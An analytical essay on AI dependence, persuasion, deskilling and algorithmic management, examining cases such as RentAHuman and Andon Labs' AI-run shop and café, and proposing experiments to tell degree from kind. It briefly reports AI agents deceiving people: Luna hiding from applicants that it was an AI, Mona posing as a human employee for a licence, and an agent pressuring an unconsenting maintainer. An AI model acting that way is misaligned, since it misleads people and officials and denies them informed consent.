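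The writers could reject any suggestion, so this is algorithmic structuring more than advice. The assistant put one side's phrases in front of them while they were working out what to say, but never told them what to think. The survey came straight after the writing, so it didn't measure whether the new opinion lasted or whether the writers would have kept it after learning about the bias.

Evidence from persuasion is more direct. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a survey answer because donors give up their own money.

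People can be persuaded and still judge for themselves. Sturgeon and colleagues cite research in which conversations with a language model substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, those conversations empowered people, because their beliefs became more accurate. Persuasion experiments could distinguish persuasion from loss of judgement by telling donors afterwards how the system had chosen its arguments and offering them their money back. Donors who declined the refund would be endorsing their decision, at least to that extent.

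### Doctors without their AI

The clearest attempt to measure dependence in skilled work is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). It covers four Polish centres for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that flags possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after.

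In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 earlier patients but only 22.4% of 648 later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so beginners' mistakes can't explain the drop.

Other changes might explain the fall in unaided detection. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided in the first. If the AI helps at all, this suggests that either the doctors' own contribution had shrunk a lot or something else had also changed. The study had no comparison centres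 without AI, so its data can't separate these explanations.

Three months is also a very short time in which to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but paid less attention because they had grown used to the system alerting them. Attention might return within days of switching the AI off, whereas lost skill would need practice to recover. In the model in which skill declines, only lost skill would produce a lasting trap. A follow-up that removed the AI and tracked the detection rate each week could show which had happened.

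*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI led students to finish mathematics homework faster but retain less knowledge, while calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had not reduced retention. It attributes this to cognitive surrender, because a chatbot can also do the reasoning that a calculator leaves to the student. A simpler explanation is that students who spend less time on a problem remember less about it. Comparing students who spent equal time on problems with and without AI would help to decide between the two explanations.

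People also report dependence themselves. Some users in the Claude conversations asked whether to shower or eat first, or said they couldn't make a decision and just cried. Sharma and colleagues rated such statements as signs of severe dependence, but nobody tested how these users managed without the chatbot. Some may have been struggling long before they started using it.

### Testing the chatbot instead of the user

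HumanAgencyBench has no human participants. Sturgeon and colleagues had one AI model write 3,000 messages from imaginary users, 500 to test each of six chatbot behaviours, and sent them to 25 models from five companies. Another AI model graded each reply, starting from ten and deducting points for each listed fault.

| Behaviour | What the chatbot should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial missing information instead of guessing | 24.2% |
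| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an unusual priority, such as a love of palindromes, instead of steering the user towards money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement in the user's message without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Help a student to reach the answer without giving it away | 33.5% |
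| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Scores could also change abruptly between versions. Three Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%.

To check the AI grader, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. The grader's ratings matched their average rating moderately well, and better than one person's ratings typically matched the others'. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as support for the grader, but it also shows how little people agree about which replies support a person's agency.

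Sturgeon and colleagues warn that a high score on their tests doesn't mean that a chatbot's users have more agency. Each test consists of one message and one reply, and the imaginary user never does anything with the reply. A real user can ignore a chatbot that tells them to quit their job, or act on a hint from one that refuses to decide for them. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the same chatbot gave the same kinds of wrong answer to two groups, but one group rejected them twice as often, a difference nobody could have predicted from the chatbot's behaviour alone.

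Some of the faults on the list might help some users. An experienced user may leave out a detail on purpose and want the chatbot's best guess rather than a question. The benchmark is more useful as a description of what chatbots offer. If a model makes a decision whenever a user asks, any restraint has to come from the user.

### People who check, refuse and learn

Many people still judge for themselves. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot at most once, though all of them could use it. Across all three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. Those who did better on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were less likely to follow them.

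People have more time to check at work. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* describes a study of 244 junior consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who had to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands to invest in. They could use a chatbot built on GPT-4 as they wished. The researchers recorded how the consultants used it, interviewed them afterwards, and sorted them into three groups.

| Group | Share | How they worked | What they learned |
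|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Went back and forth with the AI throughout, sometimes letting it lead and sometimes pushing back | How to solve problems with AI, but little about the subject |
| Centaurs | 14% | Decided for themselves what to do and how, and asked the AI specific questions | More about the subject |
| Self-automators | 27% | Handed over all or nearly all of the task | Neither |

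The centaurs made the most accurate recommendations. One centaur asked the AI for the formula for a growth rate, then did the calculation in a spreadsheet. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44% of the self-automators submitted the AI's output unchanged and the rest made only superficial edits.

The consultants chose how to work, so the study can't show that working like a centaur makes people more accurate. Those who already knew how to analyse a market may have needed less help. If so, the AI widened an existing gap, as it does in the models where a skilled person keeps the skill and a beginner never gains it. Randomly assigning some consultants to ask only specific questions would test whether working that way improves accuracy.

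The study shows that two people with the same tool and the same task can use it in very different ways. Ru similarly argues that one person's use can change over time. After a serious error, a person may use AI as much as before but start checking its sources and comparing its answers with their own. Counting how often they open the chatbot would not reveal this change. Ru also cites a survey in which knowledge workers said that AI had moved their effort from gathering information to verifying it, although those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically. These self-reports may be wrong.

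### A smooth spread or separate groups

If people who use AI differed in kind from people whom it steers, the two might form separate groups with few people in between. The consultants' division into three named types seems to fit this pattern, though researchers can name types even when people differ only by degree. Neither Walsh's account nor the institute's gives the number of consultants who were hard to place, which would help settle whether the difference is one of kind.

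Shaw and Nave also compared people who consulted the chatbot at least twice ("AI-Users") with everyone else ("Independents"). In the third experiment, without payment or feedback, the AI-Users answered 27% of questions correctly when the chatbot was wrong, and the Independents answered 42% correctly. Shaw and Nave set the dividing line before they saw the data, but the difference is close to guaranteed, since a wrong answer can hardly mislead someone who never asked for it.

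When they instead plotted accuracy against how often people used the chatbot, the curve was smooth, falling with use when the chatbot was wrong and rising when it was right. This smoothness is little evidence for a gradient account, because they had fitted a type of curve that is always smooth and would have hidden a gap in the data.

An average can also hide whether people form one group or two. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, participants with no stakes asked for advice on 5.44 of six questions on average, or 91%. That average could result from everyone asking on most questions, or from 91% of people asking on all six and 9% on none.

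The colonoscopy study included too few examinations per doctor to show whether the six-point fall in detection rate came from all 19 doctors getting slightly worse or a few getting much worse. Each doctor carried out about 34 of the later examinations without AI, and with so few, chance alone would typically shift an individual's detection rate by about seven points.

The Claude study has a large sample, but it counts conversations instead of people, so its severe cases could come from a small group of users who return repeatedly or from a much larger number who each had one such conversation. Its four severity levels come from the instructions to the AI rater, so they can't show a natural break either.

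The experiments with puzzles and film questions could have shown more, because the researchers know how often each participant asked for advice. Even with six or seven questions per person, it would be easy to see whether participants clustered at never asking and always asking. Statistical tests would be needed to check whether such a pattern was more than chance, and even a clear one would have two possible explanations. People might differ in kind, or their trust in AI might vary smoothly, with each person deciding once, at the start, whether the chatbot was worth asking. In the model of skill and reliance, the second explanation would mean a very sharp switch to whichever option seems better, which would turn small differences in trust into opposite habits.

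## Evidence from work that algorithms assign

If AI is using people anywhere today, paid work is a likely place to find it. The software that assigns work to drivers and couriers also sets their pay and can remove them from the platform. They therefore have much less freedom to ignore it than a participant in a puzzle experiment, who can ignore the chatbot and lose at most a few cents.

### One evening's shift

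Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a human manager's job, such as assigning tasks and judging performance. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on it and describes six mechanisms employers use to control workers, all of which a ride-hailing driver could encounter in one evening. Employers direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding.

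When a ride-hailing driver logs on, the app shows him a map with the busy districts in red. The app is recommending these districts, since he may stay where he is. His first offer shows a pick-up point and the fare he would receive, and he has a few seconds to respond. The app restricts him by leaving out what the passenger is paying and giving him no way to propose another price. It also records his route, his speed and the offers he turns down.

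Passengers then rate him. Suppose the app averages his last 100 trips and his rating is 4.70. A passenger who gives one star instead of five lowers it by 0.04. If the company closes accounts below 4.60, he loses the job after three such ratings. The company can replace him easily because other drivers are already logged on nearby.

The company also rewards drivers, in this case with a €30 bonus for finishing 12 trips by ten o'clock. At half past nine the driver has done 11 and wants to go home when the app offers him a €6 trip that will use €4 of fuel. The trip is worth €2 to him alone and €32 with the bonus. The company can truthfully say that he is free to refuse.

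The mechanisms also strengthen one another. If the app records refusals and those records might affect later offers, the driver can't tell whether a recommendation is really optional.

Foremen used to do all of this with a notebook and a stopwatch. Kellogg and colleagues argue that software does it more comprehensively, instantly and interactively, and that workers find it harder to see how it works. These are all differences of degree.

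### How much choice workers have left

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 firms in six countries. About 90% of the American firms used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with 79% of those in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% of those in Japan. The definition includes software that draws up a rota or logs working hours, so these figures don't mean that most employees work like ride-hailing drivers. Managers answered the survey, and they are not the best judges of how much choice their staff have.

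Evidence from workers is more direct but less systematic. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) draws on research in the United States and a dozen other countries, where platform workers described waiting without pay for 30 to 50% of their working hours. At those rates, a driver who earns €20 an hour with a passenger in the car makes €10 to €14 for each hour on the app. Some workers said that ratings and bonuses had pushed them into accepting unsafe orders, though Human Rights Watch doesn't say how many. It also cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. The accounts of ratings and bonuses are better evidence about discretion than the low earnings are, because a human dispatcher could pay just as badly.

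*Freedom under algorithms* (2025) argues that algorithmic management makes people less free because they can't foresee the results of their choices. It compares such a person to a diner who orders the healthiest dish on the menu and always gets a different one at random. She still chooses, but her choice does nothing for her health. Learned algorithms are hard to predict, and a worker can't get to know one as she would a human boss, by chatting to him or noticing his moods.

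This description fits an app whose rules change often and without notice. It fits other software less well, since an app with published rules could be easier to predict than a bad-tempered foreman. The article acknowledges that it sets no threshold for how much foresight is enough, so on its account freedom at work is also a matter of degree.

Many drivers say they have choices. Lindsey Cameron studied the ride-hailing industry for seven years for *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024) and found that many drivers liked the work and felt skilled at it. The app divides the job into many small decisions, such as whether to take the next trip. Some drivers mostly followed its prompts and others tried to game the app, but Cameron concludes that both groups ended up working hard in ways that suited the company. Their choices were real but narrow, because they could choose between trips but had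 no say in what a trip paid.

Drivers have found many ways around the software. Some Uber and Lyft drivers interviewed for *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) took breaks without logging off by parking among other drivers' cars, so that requests went to someone else. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) describes drivers who arranged to log off together so that the app would register a shortage and raise fares. A group that logs off together changes the outcome, at least until the company adjusts the software, whereas a driver who turns down a trip alone hardly overrides the app, because another driver takes the trip at the same price.

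Some Uber drivers in the UK took the company to court, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that they were workers with a right to the minimum wage, partly because Uber set the fares and penalised drivers who refused too many trips. The judges treated the control that drivers experienced through the app as control by Uber.

### When software makes the rules

The sociologist Anthony Giddens held that people draw on social structure when they act, and that their actions keep it going. In some offices, for example, nobody leaves before the boss. This rule guides each employee, but it lasts only as long as enough of them follow it. Wanda Orlikowski applied this idea to technology in the 1990s. She argued that designers build assumptions about work into software, but that the software's effect on an organisation also depends on how people use it.

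Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *People, IT, and Structuration (PIS)* that AI adds to this through what they call algorithmic structuration. Systems that assign tasks, evaluate workers and enforce rules without human intervention produce an organisation's structure in real time, as well as reflecting the structure that managers designed. This idea goes further than algorithmic structuring because it means that an organisation can make its rules by arranging what people do.

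Software that assigns work can enforce a rule without anyone's cooperation, as other machines have long done. Suppose a taxi firm gives the next airport trip to whoever has waited longest. A human dispatcher might forget this rule or favour a friend, and if he did so often enough it would stop being the rule. Software can apply it every time, whether or not the drivers respect it. Similarly, a turnstile keeps out people without tickets, and the factory engine Marx described set the pace of work for everyone in the building.

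Some newer software also changes the rules it applies. A taxi firm's system might begin sending airport trips to the drivers who accept fastest, because it has learned that this reduces cancellations. Nobody at the firm chose the new rule, and perhaps nobody will notice it. Older accounts of structure and agency don't clearly cover a rule that no person wrote and that doesn't depend on people following it to persist.

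Still, the firm chose what the system should optimise, and it gains if cancellations fall. Huang and colleagues hold that people still have to judge what is worth doing. They also propose that new technology tends to reproduce an organisation's existing power relations unless something disrupts them, as one would expect if firms use algorithms to get what they already wanted. Their paper is theoretical and presents its propositions as a guide for research, so it does not measure how often software makes rules that nobody chose.

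### Who posts the jobs on RentAHuman

A ride-hailing app has an obvious company behind it, but RentAHuman was meant to let AI agents do the hiring. So far it has attracted far more workers than jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, retrieved the site's public postings on 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after its launch. They found 303 postings, while the site reported 539,000 registered workers. Only 37 postings were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker hired.

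The 303 postings offered 12,049 places in total, because a single posting can be for hundreds of people. That was about one place for every 45 people who had signed up. Semafor reported at the time that the site had more than 11,000 job ads, but that figure probably counts places rather than ads. By early December, RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, claimed more than 787,000 profiles but gave no number of completed tasks.

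It is hard to tell how many people got any work. Mehta and Deshkumar give two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953. They write that 97% of postings had filled at least some of their places, but in their table the share of places filled is 0.8%. They may have mistaken 295 filled places for 295 postings, in which case about 2.4% of places were filled. One of them also tried a task, following an Instagram page, and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid for the work.

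Software posted 99 of the postings (32.7%) directly, without anyone filling in the web form. Of these, 47 came through a connection designed for AI agents and 52 through an ordinary programming interface. These counts show how the postings reached the site, but not who decided to make them. A person can write a short script that posts 20 jobs, and a bot can fill in a web form. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a posting made through software need not come from an autonomous AI.

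Other signs also suggested automation. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, and several accounts reused nearly identical titles. Seven postings asked people to phone an organisation, such as a library, to check details like its opening hours, and to submit the answer to an address where a program would collect it. This is good evidence that software posted some of the jobs and processed some of the results. But it doesn't show that the software decided to hire anyone, since payroll software can also send hundreds of payments in a minute without making that decision.

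The account most likely to have involved a decision by an agent is "Cursor Agent", which was named after a programming assistant and posted seven software and design tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that such assistants might hire people without the programmer's knowledge. If this one did, it chose a person as the means to somebody else's end, as in the shop queue case. However, Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person was directing the account.

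Workers couldn't tell either, because the site labelled the poster "human" on 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 that came in through software. In YeckehZaare's audit, 9% of listings in May were labelled as coming from an agent or bot. That doesn't show that the agents' share had fallen from a third, because the 9% counts labels and the third counts postings that came in through software.

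In the May audit, 404 of the 779 tasks had already been cancelled, which suggests that many listings never led to work. Of the listings labelled agent or bot, 75% required physical action, proof of location or repeated check-ins, compared with 55% of those labelled human. YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data and treats the difference as a hypothesis.

### A shop with an AI manager

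Better-documented cases come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company took a three-year lease on a shop, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to run the business. Luna, which is built on Anthropic's Claude, chose the stock and set the prices. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

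Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI, explaining that doing so "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". That is a reason to tell them, because people can't agree to work for an AI manager without knowing that it is one.

In August the company announced that Luna had fired an employee. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes its claim that this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that people were also involved in the decision. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna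 recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Luna's answer was fairly predictable once the company had pointed it to the policy and asked that question. The case shows that an AI can recommend a dismissal when someone asks it to consider one, but it is little evidence of whether Luna would have dismissed anyone unprompted. It might not have, since the lateness had gone on for months. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

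Luna seems to have had more freedom in everyday matters. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under its own name, Luna claims to have approved stock orders and changes to staff schedules without asking anyone first, and to consult "the Board" only when stuck. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, particularly when it is also publicity. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. A company that wants attention has a reason to exaggerate its agent's independence, so details that suggest less independence, such as the reminder about the policy, are easier to believe.

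Andon Labs also kept the powers that matter most to the staff. It employs them directly, with guaranteed pay, and Petersson said it would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", to which it added, "For now." The shop couldn't have kept going without the company's money. Luna put the shop's monthly costs at about $14,300 and its revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, a loss of at least $6,300.

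In the spring, the company opened a café in Stockholm managed by another agent, Mona, which hired two baristas and gives them instructions on the messaging service Slack. Fortune reports that, according to Petersson, the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. When Mona applied for an alcohol licence, it posed as an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to favour a human. Semafor reports a much smaller case, in which an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver more beer when it was running low.

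The people in these cases had at least agreed to do a job. But in August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its tests had pressured a real software maintainer who had not agreed to take part.

### What European law asks of platforms

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, a platform worker is presumed to be an employee where the facts show that the company directs and controls the work. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that these facts include automated monitoring and decision-making, and that they count whatever the contract says. The company then has to prove that the worker is really self-employed.

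A second set of rules covers the software and applies to the self-employed too.

- Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, and must consult workers' representatives before changing those systems substantially.
- They may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data while people are off duty, or try to predict who will join a union.
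- They must assess the risks to workers' data and, as Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025) notes, ensure human oversight of significant decisions.
- Workers can ask for a person to review a significant decision and can contest it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.
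- Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

The directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so it avoids the loophole that the word "solely" might have left in Article 22 of the GDPR. The imaginary driver with three angry passengers could still lose his account, but a person would have to make that decision, and the driver could demand a review.

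Most governments missed the deadline. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted three that had transposed the directive and eight, including Germany, that hadn't published a draft. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report of a survey by EUobserver, lists four of the 27 as having met the deadline: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements. Some workers elsewhere were already protected by national law. Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive* notes that Spain and Belgium had introduced their own presumptions of employment in 2021 and 2023. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and the court can fine them.

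The directive would probably not apply to a shop like Andon Market. According to Littler, it covers businesses that provide a service at least partly at a distance, at a customer's request, and that organise people's paid work as an essential part of that service. A shop that sells candles doesn't fit this description, even if software hires its staff and sets their shifts. RentAHuman fits it better, though to be covered it would also have to use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them.

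### Whose ends the work serves

The table traces who held the main powers in each case. It marks as presumptions what the published accounts leave open.

| Case | What the software chose | Who set the goal | Who paid | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing app | Which driver gets which trip, and at what fare | The company | Passengers, through the company | The company; a driver can only stop his own work |
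| RentAHuman posting made through software | Possibly the task and its terms | Unknown, presumably whoever ran the software | Presumably the account holder | Whoever ran the software, or the site |
| Andon Market | Stock, prices, whom to hire | Andon Labs | Andon Labs, and customers in part | Andon Labs |
| Andon Café | Whom to hire, what to order | Andon Labs | Presumably Andon Labs, and customers in part | Andon Labs |
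| Convention agent | To pay a person to deliver beer | Presumably the organisers | Presumably the organisers | Presumably the organisers |

The ride-hailing company uses its drivers through the app, since the company set the goal and keeps the profit. The drivers lack control, and the app may make rules that no manager chose, but neither fact gives the app a stake in their work. Even if competition spread those rules from firm to firm, as among the courier companies that copy themselves, the owners would still collect the profit.

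The RentAHuman data neither show nor rule out that AI is using people, because nobody has established whether an agent decided to hire anyone there. The account that looks like a programming assistant would be worth following up, ideally by asking its owner whether they knew about the seven postings.

Andon Market is the strongest case for saying that an AI used people. Luna had a goal, chose to hire staff to pursue it, and picked the individuals. If having an end requires only the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues test for, Luna may well have used its employees as means to a profit. But Andon Labs was also using them, for a different purpose. The Next Web reports that the company never expected the shop to make money. It wanted to find out what an AI manager would do and, if Barmann is right, to attract publicity. Employees who sold candles at a loss therefore served the company's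 purpose much more than Luna's.

The owners in these cases delegated very different amounts of choice. A ride-hailing company designs the driver's job and lets software match and price the trips, while Andon Labs let Luna decide what jobs the shop needed and who should do them. An owner can delegate more and more of these decisions while keeping control of the goal and the money, and the ability to stop the AI. Showing that an AI was using people on its own behalf would require a case where it kept employing them after its owner could no longer stop it, or no longer wanted anything from the work.

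## How to test whether the difference is one of degree or of kind

The gradient, threshold and categorical accounts make different predictions about people who already work with AI, and experiments could show that some of these predictions are wrong. Researchers can therefore compare the accounts without waiting for an AI that escapes its owner's control.

### What each account predicts

Suppose a lender gradually improves the AI that advises its loan reviewers, then gradually makes it worse again. If the difference is one of degree, reviewers should rely on the AI more as it improves and less as it declines, and their reliance at any given level of quality should be the same in both phases. At any moment, the reviewers' levels of reliance should be spread along a scale, without separate groups.

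If there is a threshold, a slight improvement in the AI should at some point cause a large change in reliance or skill. If there is also hysteresis, the lender would have to make the AI much worse than it was at that point to undo the change.

If the difference is one of kind, changing one condition, such as whose goal the AI pursues, should change the relation even if reviewers rely on the AI as much as before. Equal use can hide such a difference, as in Ru's example of two writers who each call on an AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to supply the central argument.

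All of these predictions need numbers before the data come in, or a defender can explain away almost any result. For example, a steep change alone doesn't establish a threshold. In the skill-and-reliance model, someone just below the critical sensitivity loses skill very steeply as the AI improves, but regains it by the same path.

### Looking for types

Psychologists use a statistical method to test whether people differ in kind or only in degree. Ruscio and Wang (2021), in *Taxometric Analysis*, illustrate the distinction with dogs and cats, which differ in kind, and tall and short people, who differ in degree. Paul Meehl and his colleagues introduced the method in the 1960s, and early studies used it to test whether people vulnerable to schizophrenia form a distinct type, or "taxon".

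One of its procedures, MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut"), needs at least two measures of the same trait. For 400 loan reviewers, these could be the percentage of reversed recommendations each adopts and the percentage of planted errors each misses, such as a payslip that contradicts the application.

1. Line up the reviewers by the first measure, from lowest to highest.
2. Cut the line after the 25th reviewer. Take the average of the second measure above the cut and subtract the average below it.
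3. Move the cut along the line and repeat, stopping when 25 reviewers are left above it.
4. Plot the differences against the position of the cut.
5. Swap the two measures, do it all again and average the two curves.

The table shows the differences, in percentage points of errors missed, for two imaginary sets of reviewers. In one, 300 careful reviewers miss 20% of the errors and 100 deferential ones miss 80%. In the other, the percentage missed follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. To keep the arithmetic simple, both measures rank the reviewers in the same order.

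| Cut after reviewer | Two groups | One continuum |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | 42 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |
| 200 | 30 | 32 |
| 300 | 60 | 34 |
| 375 | 48 | 42 |

If the reviewers form two groups, the difference between the two averages is largest when the cut separates the groups exactly, because any other cut leaves a mixture on one side and brings the averages closer together. If the reviewers fall on a continuum, the difference is smallest when the cut is in the middle and grows toward both ends, because the most extreme reviewers are far from everyone else.

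Other procedures look for different signs of the same structure. MAXEIG divides the line into overlapping windows and checks how strongly the remaining measures are associated within each. The association peaks in windows that mix the two groups, because people from one group tend to score higher on every measure. L-Mode combines the measures into a single score and checks whether its distribution has two humps. Ruscio and Wang advise researchers to draw a conclusion only when different procedures agree.

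Real curves are seldom as clear as those in the table, and researchers used to judge them by eye. They now simulate two artificial datasets that match the real one in sample size, distribution of scores and correlations. One dataset contains two groups and the other a continuum. The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) shows which of them produces a curve more like the real one:

CCFI = distance from the continuum curve / (distance from the continuum curve + distance from the two-group curve)

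The distance is the root-mean-square gap between the curves. If the real curve is 6 points from the continuum curve and 2 from the two-group curve, the CCFI is 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. By convention, a value below 0.45 favours a continuum, a value above 0.55 favours types, and anything between is ambiguous. According to Ruscio and Wang, treating everything from 0.40 to 0.60 as ambiguous removes most of the errors but leaves more studies without a conclusion.

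For this method, Ruscio and Wang also recommend a sample of at least 300 people. The suspected type should include at least 50 people and at least a tenth of the sample. Its members should differ from everyone else by at least 1.25 standard deviations on each measure, and the measures should be only weakly correlated within each group.

### What to expect before testing

Most psychological traits tested this way turn out to be continuous. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings that used the CCFI, on subjects ranging from depression to religious fundamentalism. Of these, 75.7% favoured a continuum, 16.7% favoured types and 7.6% were ambiguous. The overall CCFI estimate was 0.40. Among findings that didn't use the index, 57.8% favoured types, but Haslam and colleagues conclude that many of these were spurious. They call the absence of types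 a "reasonable default assumption" for personality and mental disorders.

Someone who knew nothing else about reliance on AI might therefore start with about a one-in-six chance that it forms a distinct type. The chance might be higher for compulsive chatbot use, because the few plausible types that Haslam and colleagues identified include alcohol use disorder and problem gambling. But the closest comparison with technology, internet gaming disorder, suggests a lower chance. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms* (Kliem, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) applied taxometric analysis to four representative surveys of German adolescents and found a continuum.

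This starting expectation is also about traits, whereas being used is a relation. Reviewers could differ smoothly in how much they defer, while only some of them work for a lender that has set its AI to work against their instructions. Evidence about the reviewers' traits would not reveal that difference.

No taxometric study of AI use appears to have been published. Researchers often assume that AI dependence is a continuum. *Differentiation under pressure*, a study of graduate students, defines dependence on generative AI as a continuum that includes both efficient use and the avoidance of thought. The eight-item scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* has no cut-off, so researchers interpret its scores as a matter of degree. These choices may be sensible, but they aren't evidence for the gradient account because they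 assume a continuum.

The Claude conversations don't settle the matter either. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for disempowerment mostly rose with warning signs such as the user's vulnerability. That rise fits a gradient, but it could also include a jump between two of the levels.

Clustering programs can find groups in a continuum, so sorting people into groups with one would not be a fair test. *Problematic use of the Internet is a unidimensional quasi-trait* analysed a questionnaire completed by about 2,500 people in South Africa and the United States. The questionnaire measured a single dimension, but the analysis also produced two groups, one almost free of problems and one spread along the scale. Such a hybrid of degree and kind is a real possibility for AI. Stavropoulos, Gomez and Griffiths (2021), in *In search of the optimum structural model for Internet Gaming Disorder*,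 tested a hybrid model for gaming alongside purely categorical and purely dimensional ones.

How researchers recruit people matters even more. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, simulated a trait that varied continuously and gave a diagnosis to anyone in the top 1%. They combined 1,000 people from the general population with 1,000 separately recruited people who had the diagnosis. Over 1,000 runs, the CCFI had a median of 0.88 and never fell below 0.80, although the trait had no types. When they drew all 2,000 people from the general population, the median was 0.47, which is ambiguous.

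A study that recruited half its participants from a forum for devoted chatbot users and half from people who avoid AI would make the same mistake. It would probably find two types because it left out most of the people in between.

### Why groups do not show a transition

Even if reviewers did fall into two distinct groups, this would not show that any of them had moved from one to the other. The deferential reviewers might always have been deferential, or might have trained at a lender that punished disagreement.

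Finding a single group wouldn't rule out a threshold either, because everyone might still be below it or already past it. In the skill-and-reliance model, a survey taken after the collapse would find unskilled people but no sign of the jump that made them so. To detect a transition, researchers have to follow the same people while something changes.

### Taking the AI away, or changing it

The simplest experiment is to withdraw the AI and measure how much worse people do. It needs a comparison group that has worked without AI all along, since accuracy can also fall because the cases got harder. It should also record speed, because a reviewer may keep the same accuracy by taking twice as long over each file. If the difference is one of degree, the loss should grow steadily with how much people had relied on the AI. A loss that is small up to some level of reliance and large beyond it would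 favour a threshold. Either result would be evidence about how people depend on AI, but not about who is using whom.

A second experiment raises the AI's quality in steps and then lowers it by the same steps. Suppose reviewers follow 50% of recommendations when an improving AI reaches 70% accuracy, and 65% when a declining AI returns to 70%. The gap could be hysteresis, or people could just take a few weeks to notice that the AI has got worse. Researchers can check by holding each level for longer, because a gap due to slow reactions will shrink while hysteresis will remain. They also need to test reviewers without the AI, because someone may keep following a declining AI out of misplaced trust while their own skill is intact.

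The third experiment changes the AI's goal. At first it recommends loans that borrowers are likely to repay. Then the experimenters switch it to recommending loans that earn the most in fees, including late fees from people who will eventually default. The reviewers are instructed throughout to approve only people who can repay. If they approve more of the high-fee loans after the switch, the outcome follows the AI's new goal rather than the reviewers' instructions.

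The experimenters should also run the test in reverse, leaving the AI unchanged and telling reviewers to favour first-time borrowers. If approvals barely change, the reviewers' purposes have little effect on who gets a loan. Neither test would show that the AI had ends of its own, since the experimenters chose its goals, and at a real bank the fees would go to the bank.

### A year with 700 loan reviewers

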